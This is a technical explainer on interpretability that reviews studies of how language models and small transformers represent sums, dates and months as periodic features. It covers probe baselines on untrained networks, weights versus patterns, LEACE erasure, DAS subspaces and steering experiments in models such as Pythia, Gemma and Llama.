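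Restricting the prompts to sums of at most 99 causes a different problem, because a and b are no longer independent. If a is 90, for example, b can only be between 0 and 9. The sums now cover a single cycle of period 100, so a + b, which is itself a function of a plus a function of b, predicts the cosine with an R² of 0.34 and the sine with an R² of 0.53. At period 10 the restriction hardly matters, because the best additive prediction explains at most about 2 percent of the variance over the two coordinates. A study that keeps its sums below 100, perhaps so that every answer has at most two digits, can therefore still draw the inference at short periods but not at long ones.

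### What an untrained network can do

Random layers keep much of the information in their input. The residual stream carries the input forward, and the small weights typical of a new network change it little. The layers' random output is also informative, because random projections into many dimensions roughly preserve the distances between vectors. Attention scores in a new network are close to zero, so each head takes a nearly even average over the earlier tokens. This average carries traces of a and b to the equals sign before any training.

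In an early example from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, the untrained layers of a small network cut the probe's error on images of handwritten digits from 8 percent to 2 percent. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) ran its search for interpretable features on randomly initialised copies of three language models. The random models scored 0.60 to 0.68, where chance is 0.5, and the trained ones scored 0.76 to 0.84. The paper attributes the random models' excess over chance to similarities between input embeddings that pass through the random layers.

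*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a significance test. (The title refers to a brain-imaging study that found apparent responses to photographs in a dead fish.) The researcher fits the same probe on B randomised networks and computes

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p is about 0.01. When the paper applied this test to sentiment in BERT, probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none was distinguishable from probes on the random networks.

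Which parts to randomise depends on the question. To study how Pythia-160m, a small language model, represents places, the paper kept the trained embeddings and randomised the layers above them. A ridge probe predicted latitude and longitude with an R² of about 0.45 from the embeddings and about 0.38 after the random layers. The probe did better on the trained layers than on the random ones, and the difference was clear by the end of the network. But the embeddings alone already gave most of the score.

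One might hope that sums are safe from this problem, since they require a nonlinear combination. But random layers are nonlinear too. A random MLP unit applies a curved function to x + y, where x comes from a and y from b. If the curve has a quadratic part, its output includes

(x + y)² = x² + 2xy + y²

and the middle term is a product. When x and y vary as cosines of a and b, that is one of the products in the formula for cos(2π(a+b)/T). With thousands of such units, a linear probe may be able to assemble the whole formula.

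In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze the two layers of a randomly initialised transformer and trained only its embeddings and output layer to add numbers modulo 199. The model was 100 percent accurate on pairs it had not seen, and the trained embeddings formed circles. When they trained only the output layer and left the embeddings random, accuracy was 47.9 percent on the training pairs and 0.4 percent on the test pairs, where it was about the same as guessing.

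The failed version is closest to a probe on a fully untrained network, and it suggests that such a probe would fail on new pairs. This makes full randomisation a weak control for sums. The embeddings of pretrained models already have periodic structure, so a stronger control would keep the trained embeddings and randomise only the layers. Zhong and Andreas's perfect score is an upper limit for that control, because they fitted the embeddings to the particular random layers above them, which nobody does in a control. Only a measurement can show how close the control comes to that score.

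A cheap additional control is to probe for the difference between the numbers. We have

cos(2π(a−b)/T) = cos(2πa/T) cos(2πb/T) + sin(2πa/T) sin(2πb/T)

which consists of the same two products with a plus sign between them. Random mixing should make this target about as readable as the cosine of the sum. A network that has learned to add should favour the sum.

### Pythia 1.4B before, during and after training

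Checkpoints saved during training provide baselines between the random network and the final one. In *When and How Long?*, Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) studied calendar dates in eight checkpoints of Pythia 1.4B. They used a ridge probe to predict the sine and cosine of the day of the year, and recorded the best layer at each checkpoint.

They also measured how circular the geometry was at that layer. They computed the similarity between the activations for different days, averaged it over all pairs the same number of days apart, and calculated the share of the resulting curve's Fourier power at one cycle per year.

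| Training step | Best layer | Probe R² | Circularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 0.956 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 21 | 0.956 | 0.002 |
| 16 | 14 | 0.953 | 0.001 |
| 128 | 12 | 0.960 | 0.003 |
| 512 | 23 | 0.983 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 0.995 | 0.021 |
| 50,000 | 3 | 0.998 | 0.070 |
| 143,000 | 4 | 0.998 | 0.063 |

The probe had an R² of 0.956 on an untrained network. Over training, the score rose by only 0.042, while circularity grew about thirtyfold. Circularity ended well above the 0.012 that Fadnavis and colleagues obtained at the last checkpoint after shuffling the phases. They conclude that the probe's score reflects the number of available dimensions and is weak evidence of what the network has learned.

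Most of the initial score probably has an even simpler source, the names of the months. The paper's example prompt writes its dates as "March 15th" and "June 22nd". A month covers only a twelfth of the yearly circle, so a probe that uses only the month gets an R² of about 0.98. An untrained network gives each month's name its own random vector, and those vectors are enough for a linear probe to reach that score.

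The operand argument applies here too. Moving to a later day shifts the point in a different direction in each month, so adding a separate term for the day hardly improves on 0.98. A higher score requires combining the month with the day. The scores up to step 128 are below that ceiling, and the score at step 512 is just above it. By the end, the unexplained variance is 0.002, about a tenth of what the month alone leaves. The last 0.02 of R², unlike the first 0.95, is therefore evidence of something the network learned.

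Fadnavis and colleagues measured the growth in circularity at the best layer for the probe, which moved from layer 21 to layer 4, so the comparison mixes the effect of training with a change of depth. Another of their measures produced false positives before training. They counted attention heads that seemed to link dates one or two months apart, and found 133 at step 0 but only 62 in the final model.

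### A threshold for Fourier modes

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) compared checkpoints without using a probe. They trained language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with examples of addition modulo 100. They represented the numbers with 100 arbitrary word tokens, so the models couldn't rely on digits or on how people use numbers in text.

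At each layer, they averaged the activations over all prompts with the same answer. This gives P mean vectors, where P is 100. After subtracting the overall mean, they computed the fraction of the variance at each frequency:

share(k) = Σⱼ (⟨cₖ, Vⱼ⟩² + ⟨sₖ, Vⱼ⟩²) / Σⱼ ‖Vⱼ‖²

Here Vⱼ lists the values of coordinate j for the P answers, and cₖ and sₖ are the cosine and sine waves with k cycles, scaled to length one. If the variance were spread evenly, each frequency would have a share of 2/(P − 1), or about 0.020. Huang and colleagues count a frequency as a Fourier mode when its share is more than twice that, or about 0.040. They then add up the modes found at all layers. Models with more modes were generally more accurate on new pairs.

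Averaging by answer is a good choice because it removes copied operands. Over a complete grid of pairs, u(a) + v(b) has the same average for every answer. The threshold is also high enough to exclude pure noise, because independent noise in 2,048 coordinates (the width of the 1-billion-parameter model) would typically make the shares vary by only about 2 percent around the even value.

The threshold is much less effective against smooth change. If the mean vectors lay along a straight line from 0 to 99, the waves with one, two and three cycles would have shares of 0.61, 0.15 and 0.07, and all three would count as modes. This probably matters little for arbitrary tokens, but it would matter for ordinary numbers. The threshold is stricter at period 2 than at other periods because the sine is zero there, so an even spread gives that frequency only half the usual share.

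A mode count also doesn't measure the strength of the signal. The shares at each layer add up to one, so a clear mode can have a large share even when the total variation is very small. The residual stream carries information forward, so a mode that one layer writes may be counted again at every later layer.

### The layer with the highest score

The same persistence makes the peak of a layer curve a poor guide to location. Once a layer has written the feature, later layers can have equally high scores without doing anything to it. *Refit the Probe* points out that when several layers have a perfect score, the "best" one depends only on how the software breaks ties. In every pretrained model the paper examined, the probe's score peaked several blocks after the layer where removing the probe's direction did the most damage.

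The score can also keep rising after the computation has finished, for instance if later layers amplify the feature or remove other variation around it. Near the end of the network, the probe may be reading the answer the model is about to write. If the probe's output matches the model's wrong answers better than the true sums, it is probably reading the coming token. Questions about months separate the sum from the answer more cleanly. Six months after August is February, but the intermediate sum is 8 + 6 = 14. Feucht and colleagues could read such sums from layer 18 with probes trained on ordinary addition.

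Some studies have directly compared the layer where a probe scores highest with the layer where intervening works best. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) steered speech-recognition models along directions associated with the speaker's sex or age. For sex in Whisper, the probe was most accurate at layer 9, while steering helped most at layer 23, and the rank correlation between probe accuracy and steering benefit across layers was 0.004. For age in HuBERT, the best layer was 13 for the probe and 12 for steering, and the correlation was 0.64. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* found the strongest digit code in two of its models at a site where none of its edits changed the answer. A probe's scores across layers can therefore be a useful guide to where to start looking, but one can't know in advance whether they will be.

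*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) warns that a concept can be readable at a layer that doesn't form it. When tracing how a concept arises, the paper therefore doesn't simply choose the most accurate layer, and requires accuracy within 2 to 8 percent of the peak only as an additional condition.

Choosing the peak layer on the test data also adds bias. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which probes models of brain recordings, found that choosing the layer on separate validation data instead lowered the peak score by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In 9 of 36 comparisons, an apparent advantage of a middle layer over the output disappeared. The largest remaining advantage was 0.202, but the untrained version of that model had a similar curve, so the paper attributes the advantage to the architecture.

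A jump in the score at the last layer may come from the software rather than the network. *Refit the Probe* notes that for Pythia models, a widely used software option returns the residual stream at every point except the last, where it returns a normalised version. For Mamba, a non-transformer design, the vector labelled as the residual is one block behind, so the layer numbers can also be wrong.

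## Why can a direction that decodes a number have no effect on the answer?

A network can hold the same feature in two places and use only one of them. Suppose an activation has two coordinates:

h₁ = z + ε, h₂ = z

Here z is the feature, say the cosine of a number at period 10 rescaled to a variance of 1, and ε is unrelated noise with a variance of 0.25. The later layers compute the answer from h₁ and ignore h₂. A linear probe for z gives h₁ a weight of 0 and h₂ a weight of 1, because h₂ is a noise-free copy of z, and the probe reaches an R² of 1. Setting h₂ to zero leaves the answer unchanged. Setting h₁ to zero ruins the answer, although h₁ alone predicts z with an R² of only 0.8.

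In a transformer, the clean copy could be left in the residual stream from the token embedding, or it could serve some other task.

### Weights, patterns and gradients

The example follows from how least squares works. With everything centred on zero, a probe without a penalty minimises the average of (z − w·h)². Setting the derivative to zero gives Σw = c, so

w = Σ⁻¹c

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and c lists the covariance of each coordinate with z. In the example, Σ has the rows (1.25, 1) and (1, 1), c is (1, 1), and w is (0, 1).

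The vector c is the pattern, the direction in which the average activation moves as z increases. Both coordinates rise with z, so both appear in the pattern, but only one has a nonzero weight. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) distinguished the weights, which extract the signal, from the pattern, which shows where the signal appears, in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Researchers working with brain recordings had been reading maps of decoder weights as maps of brain activity. Multiplying the weights by Σ recovers the pattern.

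The inverse covariance gives more weight to directions along which little else varies, even if the feature is faint there. A ridge penalty reduces this effect by changing the weights to (Σ + λI)⁻¹c, up to the scaling of λ, so their direction approaches that of c as λ grows. Two researchers who fit probes to the same activations with different penalties may therefore delete different directions.

Neither vector depends on the later layers. Their response to a small edit depends on the gradient g, which lists how fast the output f changes with each coordinate. Deleting a unit direction ŵ subtracts (ŵ·h)ŵ from the activation and changes the output by approximately

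(ŵ·h)(ŵ·g)

In the example, g is (1, 0) and ŵ is (0, 1), so the change is zero. Fadnavis and colleagues prove a general version of this. To first order, and if activations vary equally in all directions, deleting the top eigenvector of the average of ggᵀ does the most damage. They argue that Σ⁻¹c need not be that eigenvector in a deep network.

That is right for an arbitrary network, but training may bring the two directions closer together. If the noise in h₁ causes wrong answers, gradient descent will tend to shift the later layers towards using h₂. The noisy copy is more likely to stay in use when its noise rarely causes wrong answers. How far apart the two directions lie in a trained network therefore has to be measured.

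The same algebra can produce a false positive. Haufe and colleagues warn that a channel with no signal can get a large weight because it helps to cancel noise. Let h₁ = z − u and h₂ = u, where u is something unrelated to z, such as the wording of the prompt. The best probe for z is h₁ + h₂, which weights both coordinates equally even though h₂ contains no information about z. Deleting the probe's direction changes h₂ from u to u − z/2. If a later layer uses h₂ to identify the wording, the answer may get worse, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the network was using z.

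### Deleting a direction and erasing a feature

In the first example, a new probe can still predict z from h₁ with an R² of 0.8 after h₂ is deleted, and the later layers can still use the information that remains.

*LEACE* (2023) shows that an edit of the form Ph + b removes all linear information about z if and only if Pc = 0, so the edit has to cancel the pattern. Deleting the weight direction does this only when the weights and the pattern are parallel, for example when the activations have equal variance in every direction. *MidSteer* (2026) proves a matching result for steering, that deleting a concept's direction is optimal erasure if the activations have zero mean and identity covariance.

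Many edits satisfy the condition. The method that gives *LEACE* its name, least-squares concept erasure, picks the one that changes the activations least on average. For a single target its formula reduces to

h' = h − c · w·(h − μ) / (w·c)

where μ is the mean activation. The weights estimate how much of the feature is present, and the edit subtracts that amount along the pattern. In the first example w·h is z and w·c is 1, so the edit subtracts z from both coordinates and leaves (ε, 0). The answer is ruined. The same probe, with the same perfect R², therefore gives a null result under one edit and a total loss under the other.

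An older method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), deletes the probe's direction, fits a new probe, deletes its direction, and repeats. Two rounds would remove z from the example, but they would also remove ε, because no dimensions would be left.

LEACE guarantees that the best linear prediction of the feature is a constant, so R² falls to 0. For a feature with discrete classes, it makes all the class averages equal, so no linear classifier can beat a constant guess under any convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still rank examples better than chance, because equal averages don't imply equal distributions.

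The restriction to linear information matters a good deal for numbers. Suppose a researcher uses LEACE to erase the sine and cosine at period 10 from activations that also contain a period-5 circle and parity. Over complete cycles, those features are uncorrelated with the erased ones, so LEACE does not remove them. The period-5 circle narrows the last digit to two candidates that differ by 5, and parity determines which is correct. A later nonlinear layer could therefore rebuild the period-10 feature exactly.

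The guarantee also applies only where the researcher makes the edit, and only to activations distributed like those used to fit the edit. Attention in a later layer can bring the feature back from another token position. *LEACE* therefore includes a procedure called concept scrubbing, which erases the feature at every layer in turn. After any edit, a researcher can refit the probe with little compute to find out how much of the feature remains.

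### Dates and durations in Gemma 2 2B

In one published case, a language model appears not to use a circular representation of the date that a probe can decode. Fadnavis and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 2 2B questions such as how many days lie between March 15th and June 22nd (99), and it answered 42 percent of them correctly. A ridge probe predicted the sine and cosine of the day of the year with an R² of 0.981 at layer 1, where the researchers intervened, and up to 0.996 elsewhere. Deleting the probe's plane lowered accuracy by 0.6 points.

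They then used gradient descent to find a four-dimensional subspace at the same layer. Deleting that subspace lowered accuracy from 42 percent to 0, while deleting random four-dimensional subspaces lowered it by 0.04 points on average. Deleting optimised subspaces in three other models, of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, lowered accuracy from 44–51 percent to 0–6 percent.

The average angle between the probe's plane and the optimised subspace was about 88 degrees. To calculate it, one finds the pair of directions, one from each subspace, with the smallest angle between them, repeats the search among directions perpendicular to those already chosen, and averages the resulting angles.

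Random subspaces have almost the same angle. In d dimensions, the squared coordinates of a random unit vector add up to 1, so each averages 1/d. The squared length of the vector's projection onto a k-dimensional subspace therefore averages k/d, which gives a typical angle of

arccos √(k/d)

With d = 2,304, this is 88.3 degrees for k = 2 and 87.6 degrees for k = 4. Averaging the angles themselves gives a slightly higher figure, 88.0 degrees for random four-dimensional subspaces. Fadnavis and colleagues conclude that the probe is no closer to the computation than a random direction, and suggest that probes in general have this failing.

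### What the optimised subspace contains

Fadnavis and colleagues call their search distributed alignment search (DAS), but it involves no interchange interventions. Instead, it looks for the subspace whose deletion does the most damage. (The main text describes the training as minimising the loss on the correct answer, but the list of notation has "maximise", and the final losses are negative, which is impossible for a log loss unless its sign has been flipped.)

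Deleting the four directions does much more damage than removing the duration alone would. After the deletion, none of the model's answers began with a number, whereas a model that had only lost track of the dates would probably still give a number, and sometimes the right one. The loss on the correct token rose by 68.8 nats, although a model that guessed evenly among Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens would have a loss of only about 12.5. Deleting the directions one at a time raised the loss by just 1.16 nats in total. The researchers read this as cooperation within a single mechanism, but it would also fit an activation pushed so far from its normal range that later layers fail.

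Some checks count against a general breakdown. With the same subspace deleted, the model still answered all 80 simple additions and all 80 counting problems correctly. Searches from different random starts found subspaces only 12 to 34 degrees apart, so the optimiser was not choosing them arbitrarily. The subspace is specific to something about these prompts, but that may be their form. Deleting it lowered accuracy from 36 to 0 percent on the original wording, but only from 17.5 to 8.5 percent when the questions were worded differently. The dictionary features closest to the subspace at layer 1 responded to forms of "to be", such as the "is" at the end of a prompt that should be completed with a number.

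Random subspaces are also a weak control for an optimised one. The optimised subspace held 19 percent of the activation's length and a random one 4 percent, a ratio of more than 20 to 1 in squared length. More importantly, the optimised subspace came from 400 steps of gradient descent aimed at reducing accuracy, while the random one was not optimised at all. A fairer control would repeat the search outside the first subspace. If it found four more directions that also took accuracy to zero, there would be less reason to think that the model computes durations in the first four.

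### Does the angle predict the damage?

In 2,304 dimensions, two small subspaces are usually nearly perpendicular, so an angle of 88 degrees between the probe's plane and the optimised subspace needs no special explanation. The angle does rule out the plane lying mostly inside that subspace. But it doesn't reliably predict what deleting a subspace will do, as the researchers' comparison of methods at layer 1 shows.

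| What the edit removes | Change in accuracy (points) | Mean angle to the optimised subspace |
|---|---|---|
| The probe's plane | −0.6 | 87.9° |
| Four INLP directions | 0.0 | 88.1° |
| The LEACE subspace | +1.0 | 86.8° |
| Directions separating the average activations (mean projection) | −18.5 | 87.3° |
| The top four principal components | −18.5 | 86.7° |
| Random subspaces, on average | −0.04 | 88.0° |
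| The optimised subspace | −42 | 0° |

Mean projection lowers the score by 18.5 points and LEACE doesn't lower it at all, even though the LEACE subspace is slightly closer to the optimised one. Fadnavis and colleagues prove a bound that links the angle between a subspace and the optimised one to the damage. The bound assumes that activations vary equally in every direction, but in their data about a dozen directions account for most of the variation between dates.

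The probe's plane consists of weights, while LEACE subtracts along patterns. The weights are no closer to the optimised subspace than a random direction is, but the patterns are. The squared cosines between the LEACE subspace and the optimised subspace add up to 0.022, which is still small but about three times the random average of 0.007 and about six standard deviations above it. In the two-coordinate example, the weights are at 90 degrees to the gradient and the pattern is at 45 degrees.

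### Layer, position and prompt

The researchers chose layer 1 for its probe score of 0.993, although layer 3 scored slightly higher, at 0.995. In another analysis, they estimated how much each layer's attention heads contributed to the answer. Layer 1 ranked near the bottom and layer 24 ranked highest. They also found that the angle stays near 89 degrees across all 26 layers, but they measured it between each layer's probe and the optimised subspace from layer 1, so the result can't show whether a later probe lines up with whatever affects the answer at its own layer.

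The position of the edit may matter even more. According to the implementation notes, the edit applies to the position just before the answer, which leaves the two dates intact earlier in the prompt. The researchers traced the main flow of date information to attention heads in layers 11 and 12. If this is right, deleting the date from the last position at layer 1 would do little, because the model can retrieve it from the earlier positions ten layers later. The pseudocode doesn't specify a position, and if the edit covered all of them, the null result would be considerably stronger.

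Fadnavis and colleagues also fitted the probe on different prompts from those they used to test its effect. They fitted it on 3,650 activations, ten for each day of the year, and then deleted its plane while the model answered questions that contained two dates. There, less than 0.2 percent of the activation's squared length lay in the probe's plane at any token. The plane could still carry some information about the dates despite this small share, but a high score on the first set of prompts doesn't guarantee that the same directions carry both dates in the second.

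These objections weaken the LEACE result less than they weaken the angle result. Deleting a probe's plane could leave accuracy unchanged because a second linear copy remains at the same site. LEACE is designed to remove every such copy, and INLP removes several, yet neither lowered accuracy. The model's answers therefore probably didn't depend on linear day-of-year information at the site of the edit, though they could have depended on information at other positions or in a nonlinear code. The researchers also fitted the erasers on the single-date activations, so LEACE's guarantee may not hold for the duration questions. Refitting a probe for each date after the edit would show whether it does. With only a few hundred questions, a real accuracy loss of two or three points could also go unnoticed.

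The same protocol gave a similar result on single-digit addition. The probe had an R² of 1.0, but deleting its direction left accuracy at 100 percent, while deleting an optimised subspace lowered accuracy to 32 percent. The experiment used only 25 prompts and intervened at layer 2, so later layers may still have been able to read both numbers from earlier positions.

### Other probes, used and unused

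In other networks, deleting a probe direction sometimes has little effect and sometimes changes behaviour. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studied recurrent networks that solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes, and found that deleting probe directions had about as little effect as deleting random ones. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), by contrast, deleting a direction that separates true statements from false ones changed a language model's behaviour on 18.1 percent of statements, while removing 16 random features from a learned dictionary changed it on 0.7 percent. So the direction a probe reads is not always orthogonal to what the network uses.

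Probes can also recover little from a site that affects the answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tested vision transformers trained to count objects. In the last layer, the tokens for the objects encoded the count clearly, but swapping them had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, swapping the same tokens changed the answer, although probes recovered little of the count from them. A low probe score is therefore not good evidence that a site is unimportant.

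Comparisons between models provide weaker evidence. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) fitted syntax probes to 32 models and found that probe accuracy didn't significantly predict overall accuracy on a large set of grammar tests. Even when a probe correctly identified the grammatical link that a test depended on, its success matched the model's only 40 to 60 percent of the time. The study is correlational, so it can't show that any one model fails to use what the probe found.

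### A decodable quotient that the output does not receive

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, tested the use of decodable quantities by controlling what passes along a particular route. They trained small ten-layer transformers to convert numbers between bases. A prompt gives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and the network must produce

⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the answer is 15. Three networks trained from different starting points averaged 99.83 percent accuracy on combinations of number and base that were absent from their training data.

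The formula suggests computing B^D, dividing N by it, rounding down, and taking the remainder, in that order. Linear probes seemed to find these steps in roughly the right places. On the token for D, they predicted B^D with an R² of 1.00 at layer 0 and the quotient N/B^D with an R² of 0.96 at layer 2. At the output, they predicted the answer with an R² of 0.94 in the last layer. A linear regression on N, B and D themselves reached only 0.50 for the quotient.

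However, the quotient's score has a simpler explanation than division. When D is 0, the quotient is N, which can be as large as 999, and for any higher D it is usually small. Over the full range of numbers and bases, a quantity that equals N when D is 0 and is constant otherwise would predict the quotient with an R² of about 0.97. A probe can therefore score 0.96 on activations that don't reflect any division by B. This may also be why Darade and Thorat could decode the quotient well from untrained networks, since random nonlinear layers can combine N with a signal for D = 0. At every layer, training closed at most a third of the gap between the untrained score on the D token and a perfect score.

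To find out what the output receives from the D token, the researchers first blocked the output positions from attending to it. Blocking this attention in layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75 percent, but blocking it in layers 1 to 9 lowered accuracy to 35 percent. The output relies mostly on what it receives in very early layers, before the quotient is most decodable.

They then replaced only the vectors that the output positions receive from the D token, using those from a second prompt. The quotient depends on both N and B, so if these vectors carried it, the answer should change when the second prompt had a different N or B.

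| What differs in the second prompt | Original answer kept | Second prompt's answer produced |
|---|---|---|
| N only | 100% | 0% |
| B only | 100% | 0% |
| D only | 0% | 99.84% |

The D token supplied the output with the digit position and apparently nothing else that affected the answer. The quotient, or whatever the probe detected instead, was in that token's activations but did not affect the answer through them.

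This design avoids several problems with the study of dates. The replacement vectors come from real prompts, so they are less likely than a deletion to push the network outside its normal range. The change in D is also a positive control, because it shows that the swap can change the answer when the route carries something relevant.

Darade and Thorat searched for the smallest set of attention routes that preserved most of the accuracy, and found that N, B and D travelled to the output largely separately. The reduced network kept about a fifth of the possible connections and was still 93.4 percent accurate. They didn't work out how the output positions combine the three inputs, and they don't rule out that the network computes the quotient there.

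## What happened when researchers changed the decoded periodic features?

In Llama-3.1-8B, changing the periodic features that a Fourier probe decodes often changes the model's answers in the intended way. In Gemma 4 12B, and in six models that count repeated items, similar changes had almost no effect. The researchers also intervened at different places and with different strengths, so the difference in results may not be due to the models alone.

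### Removing waves from a layer

Zhou and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2024 on the GPT-2-XL model they had fine-tuned to add. Each attention module and each MLP raises or lowers the score of every candidate answer, and those scores can be written as a sum of slow and fast waves over the numbers. The researchers filtered out either the slow waves or the fast ones and measured accuracy again. Removing the slow waves reduced accuracy far more in the MLPs than in attention, while removing the fast waves reduced it more in attention. They concluded that the MLPs mostly approximate the size of the answer and attention mostly determines its remainders, such as whether it is odd or even.

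The harm from removing fast waves was to be expected. Slow waves have nearly the same value at 57 and 58, so any module that helps separate those two answers must contribute fast waves, even if it works from a lookup table. The filter's different effects on attention and the MLPs are more informative. But removing a whole band can't show that periods 2, 5 and 10 matter more than the others in that band.

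*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* tests specific waves in one-layer transformers trained on arithmetic modulo 113. The models learned each task in two artificial languages that share no tokens. For every pair of numbers a and b, the researchers recorded the activations of the MLP's 512 neurons at the equals sign, giving each neuron a 113 by 113 grid. They split the grids into waves and chose the five frequencies with the most energy among the waves that depend only on a + b. In one edit, they kept the mean and those five frequencies and discarded everything else. In the other, they removed only the five frequencies.

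In the 20 models trained on addition alone, accuracy stayed at 100 percent when researchers kept only the five frequencies and fell by 99.2 points, to about the level of guessing, when they removed those five. Across all training conditions, average accuracy with only the five frequencies ranged from 94.1 to 100 percent and was lowest in models that had also learned to pick the larger of two numbers. Removing the five frequencies lowered every model's accuracy by at least 96 points.

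Unlike deleting a probe's plane, this edit removes a wave from every neuron in the layer, so no second copy can survive there. The layer also feeds directly into the output, so no later layer can rebuild what is missing. The researchers didn't try removing five other frequencies for comparison, but removing all the others at once did little harm, which serves the same purpose. In a related test on the addition-only models, removing the eight directions in the final residual stream along which the answers varied most lowered the score by 99 points, compared with 0.1 points for eight random directions.

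### Steering Llama-3.1-8B with probes trained on addition

Feucht and colleagues (May 2026) used their addition probes to change Llama-3.1-8B's answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours. If the prompt is "four months after March", the numbers are 4 and 3 and the sum is 7. Changing the sum to 6 should change the answer from July to June.

For a target sum n′, the edit is

h′ = h + Σ_T [(α r_T sin θ_T − ŝ_T) ŵ_sin,T + (α r_T cos θ_T − ĉ_T) ŵ_cos,T]

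Here ŝ_T and ĉ_T are the sine and cosine that the probe predicts before the edit, and θ_T = 2πn′/T is the angle of the target sum. The radius r_T = √(ŝ_T² + ĉ_T²) is the original point's distance from the centre of the circle. The two ŵ are the probe's weight vectors, scaled to length one. With α = 1, the edit is meant to turn the point to the new angle without changing its radius, but Feucht and colleagues needed α = 10.

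The researchers applied the edit at layer 18, on the last token of the prompt. They changed periods 2, 5 and 10 for weekdays, periods 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 for months and hours, and periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 for addition. They chose these periods by how much the probes overlapped with subspaces that distributed alignment search (DAS) had found for each task. In all four tasks, the average probability after steering was concentrated on the intended answers.

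The transfer between tasks is the most convincing part of this result, because there is no reason to expect that editing directions peculiar to the probe's training prompts would turn July into June. The edit was less dependable on individual prompts. It worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January". Feucht and colleagues present the results as heatmaps of output probabilities, without an overall success rate or a comparison with random directions. Their steering test for addition used only numbers up to 10 and targets up to 23, so it provides little evidence about larger sums.

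The weekday results depend on an assumption about which number the model gives to Monday. When the researchers copied activations between addition and weekday prompts, the results fitted best with Monday as 5. For steering, they fitted best with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for this, but the two numberings may be the same. If Monday is 5, then Saturday is 10, Sunday is 11 and the next Monday is 12. Steering at periods 2, 5 and 10 sets only the last digit, so it can't distinguish 10 from 0 or 12 from 2. Still, choosing the numbering after seeing the results gave the weekday test several chances to succeed.

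### From months to numbers and back

Feucht and colleagues found that the model represents 3 and 15 differently when it adds months. They would be the same point if the model added by moving around a twelve-month circle. The researchers took the part of a month question's activation that controls the answer and copied it into an addition prompt. This made the model write the sum, such as 14 for "six months after August". The swap worked for more than 60 percent of the prompts, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. It never raised the probability of a month.

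Researchers also ran the swap in the other direction. Copying from "6+8=" into a month question should give February, because 14 is two months past a full cycle of 12. The predicted answer appeared at least 40 percent of the time in all three tasks. For months, it appeared about as often as the unedited model answers correctly.

These swaps even recovered correct sums from questions the model got wrong. For example, the model fails on "twenty months after October", but the copied activation can yield the correct sum, 30. Among month questions with wrong answers, 63 percent of swaps gave the correct sum. In those cases, the model had apparently added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

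The model does have a circle of months, which a probe can decode throughout the layers on the token that names the month. On the last token, the researchers couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although they could already control the answer just after layer 18. They searched only the five directions in which the activations varied most, so they could have missed a faint circle. But the model's errors also suggest that it doesn't compute the answer on a circle, where passing December should be no harder than passing any other month. The model answered every month question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 55 percent of questions when the answer wrapped around into the next year.

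### Twenty-eight neurons

Feucht and colleagues also looked for the neurons that produce the sum. They took the subspace that DAS had found for the answer to addition prompts and selected the MLP neurons at layer 18 whose output vectors lay well inside it. Only 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of the layer, passed the threshold. The table shows the model's percentage accuracy for offsets of up to one full cycle in the three cyclic tasks.

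| Task | Unedited model | Only the 28 neurons active in this MLP | The 28 neurons set to zero | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95 | 86 | 24 | 0.5 |
| Hours | 93 | 81 | 51 | 4 |
| Months | 81 | 78 | 37 | 8 |
| Weekdays | 92 | 90 | 41 | 14 |

For addition, silencing 28 neurons lowered accuracy by about 70 points, while silencing all the others in the same MLP lowered it by 8. This is a better comparison than silencing 28 random neurons, because it removes far more of the layer and still does less damage. Most of the additional errors came from sums of two large numbers, so the threshold probably excluded some neurons that handle long periods. The 28 neurons also mattered when the researchers reworded the questions. On one version of the weekday question, silencing them lowered accuracy from 95 to 50 percent.

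The selection didn't use sines, cosines or periods, yet the chosen neurons turned out to be periodic. Each one's activation rises and falls with the sum at a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and each one writes into the Fourier plane that the probe had found for the same period. The probe, DAS and the neurons' own weights therefore lead to related directions, which is much stronger evidence than any of them alone. (Whether the neurons add by rotating angles, as the helix account proposes, is a separate question.)

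Silencing all 28 neurons removes every period at once, along with anything else they contribute. In a narrower test, Feucht and colleagues silenced only the two neurons at period 2, one of which responds to odd sums and the other to even sums. Probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours, which have the opposite parity. General damage to the network would also lower accuracy, but it would be unlikely to produce this pattern of errors.

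### A circle of weekdays that affects the answer

An earlier experiment seems to contradict the finding that Llama adds months as ordinary numbers. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found circles of weekdays and months in language models and showed that changing a point on the circle changes the model's answer. They first found the circles without labels, using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, clusters of similar entries traced out the days in order.

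They then gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama answered 143 of 144 month questions and 29 of 49 weekday questions correctly. GPT-2 got 10 month questions and 8 weekday questions right, about what guessing would give, even though it arranges both months and weekdays in circles. A model can therefore arrange the weekdays in a circle without being able to count forward from one to another.

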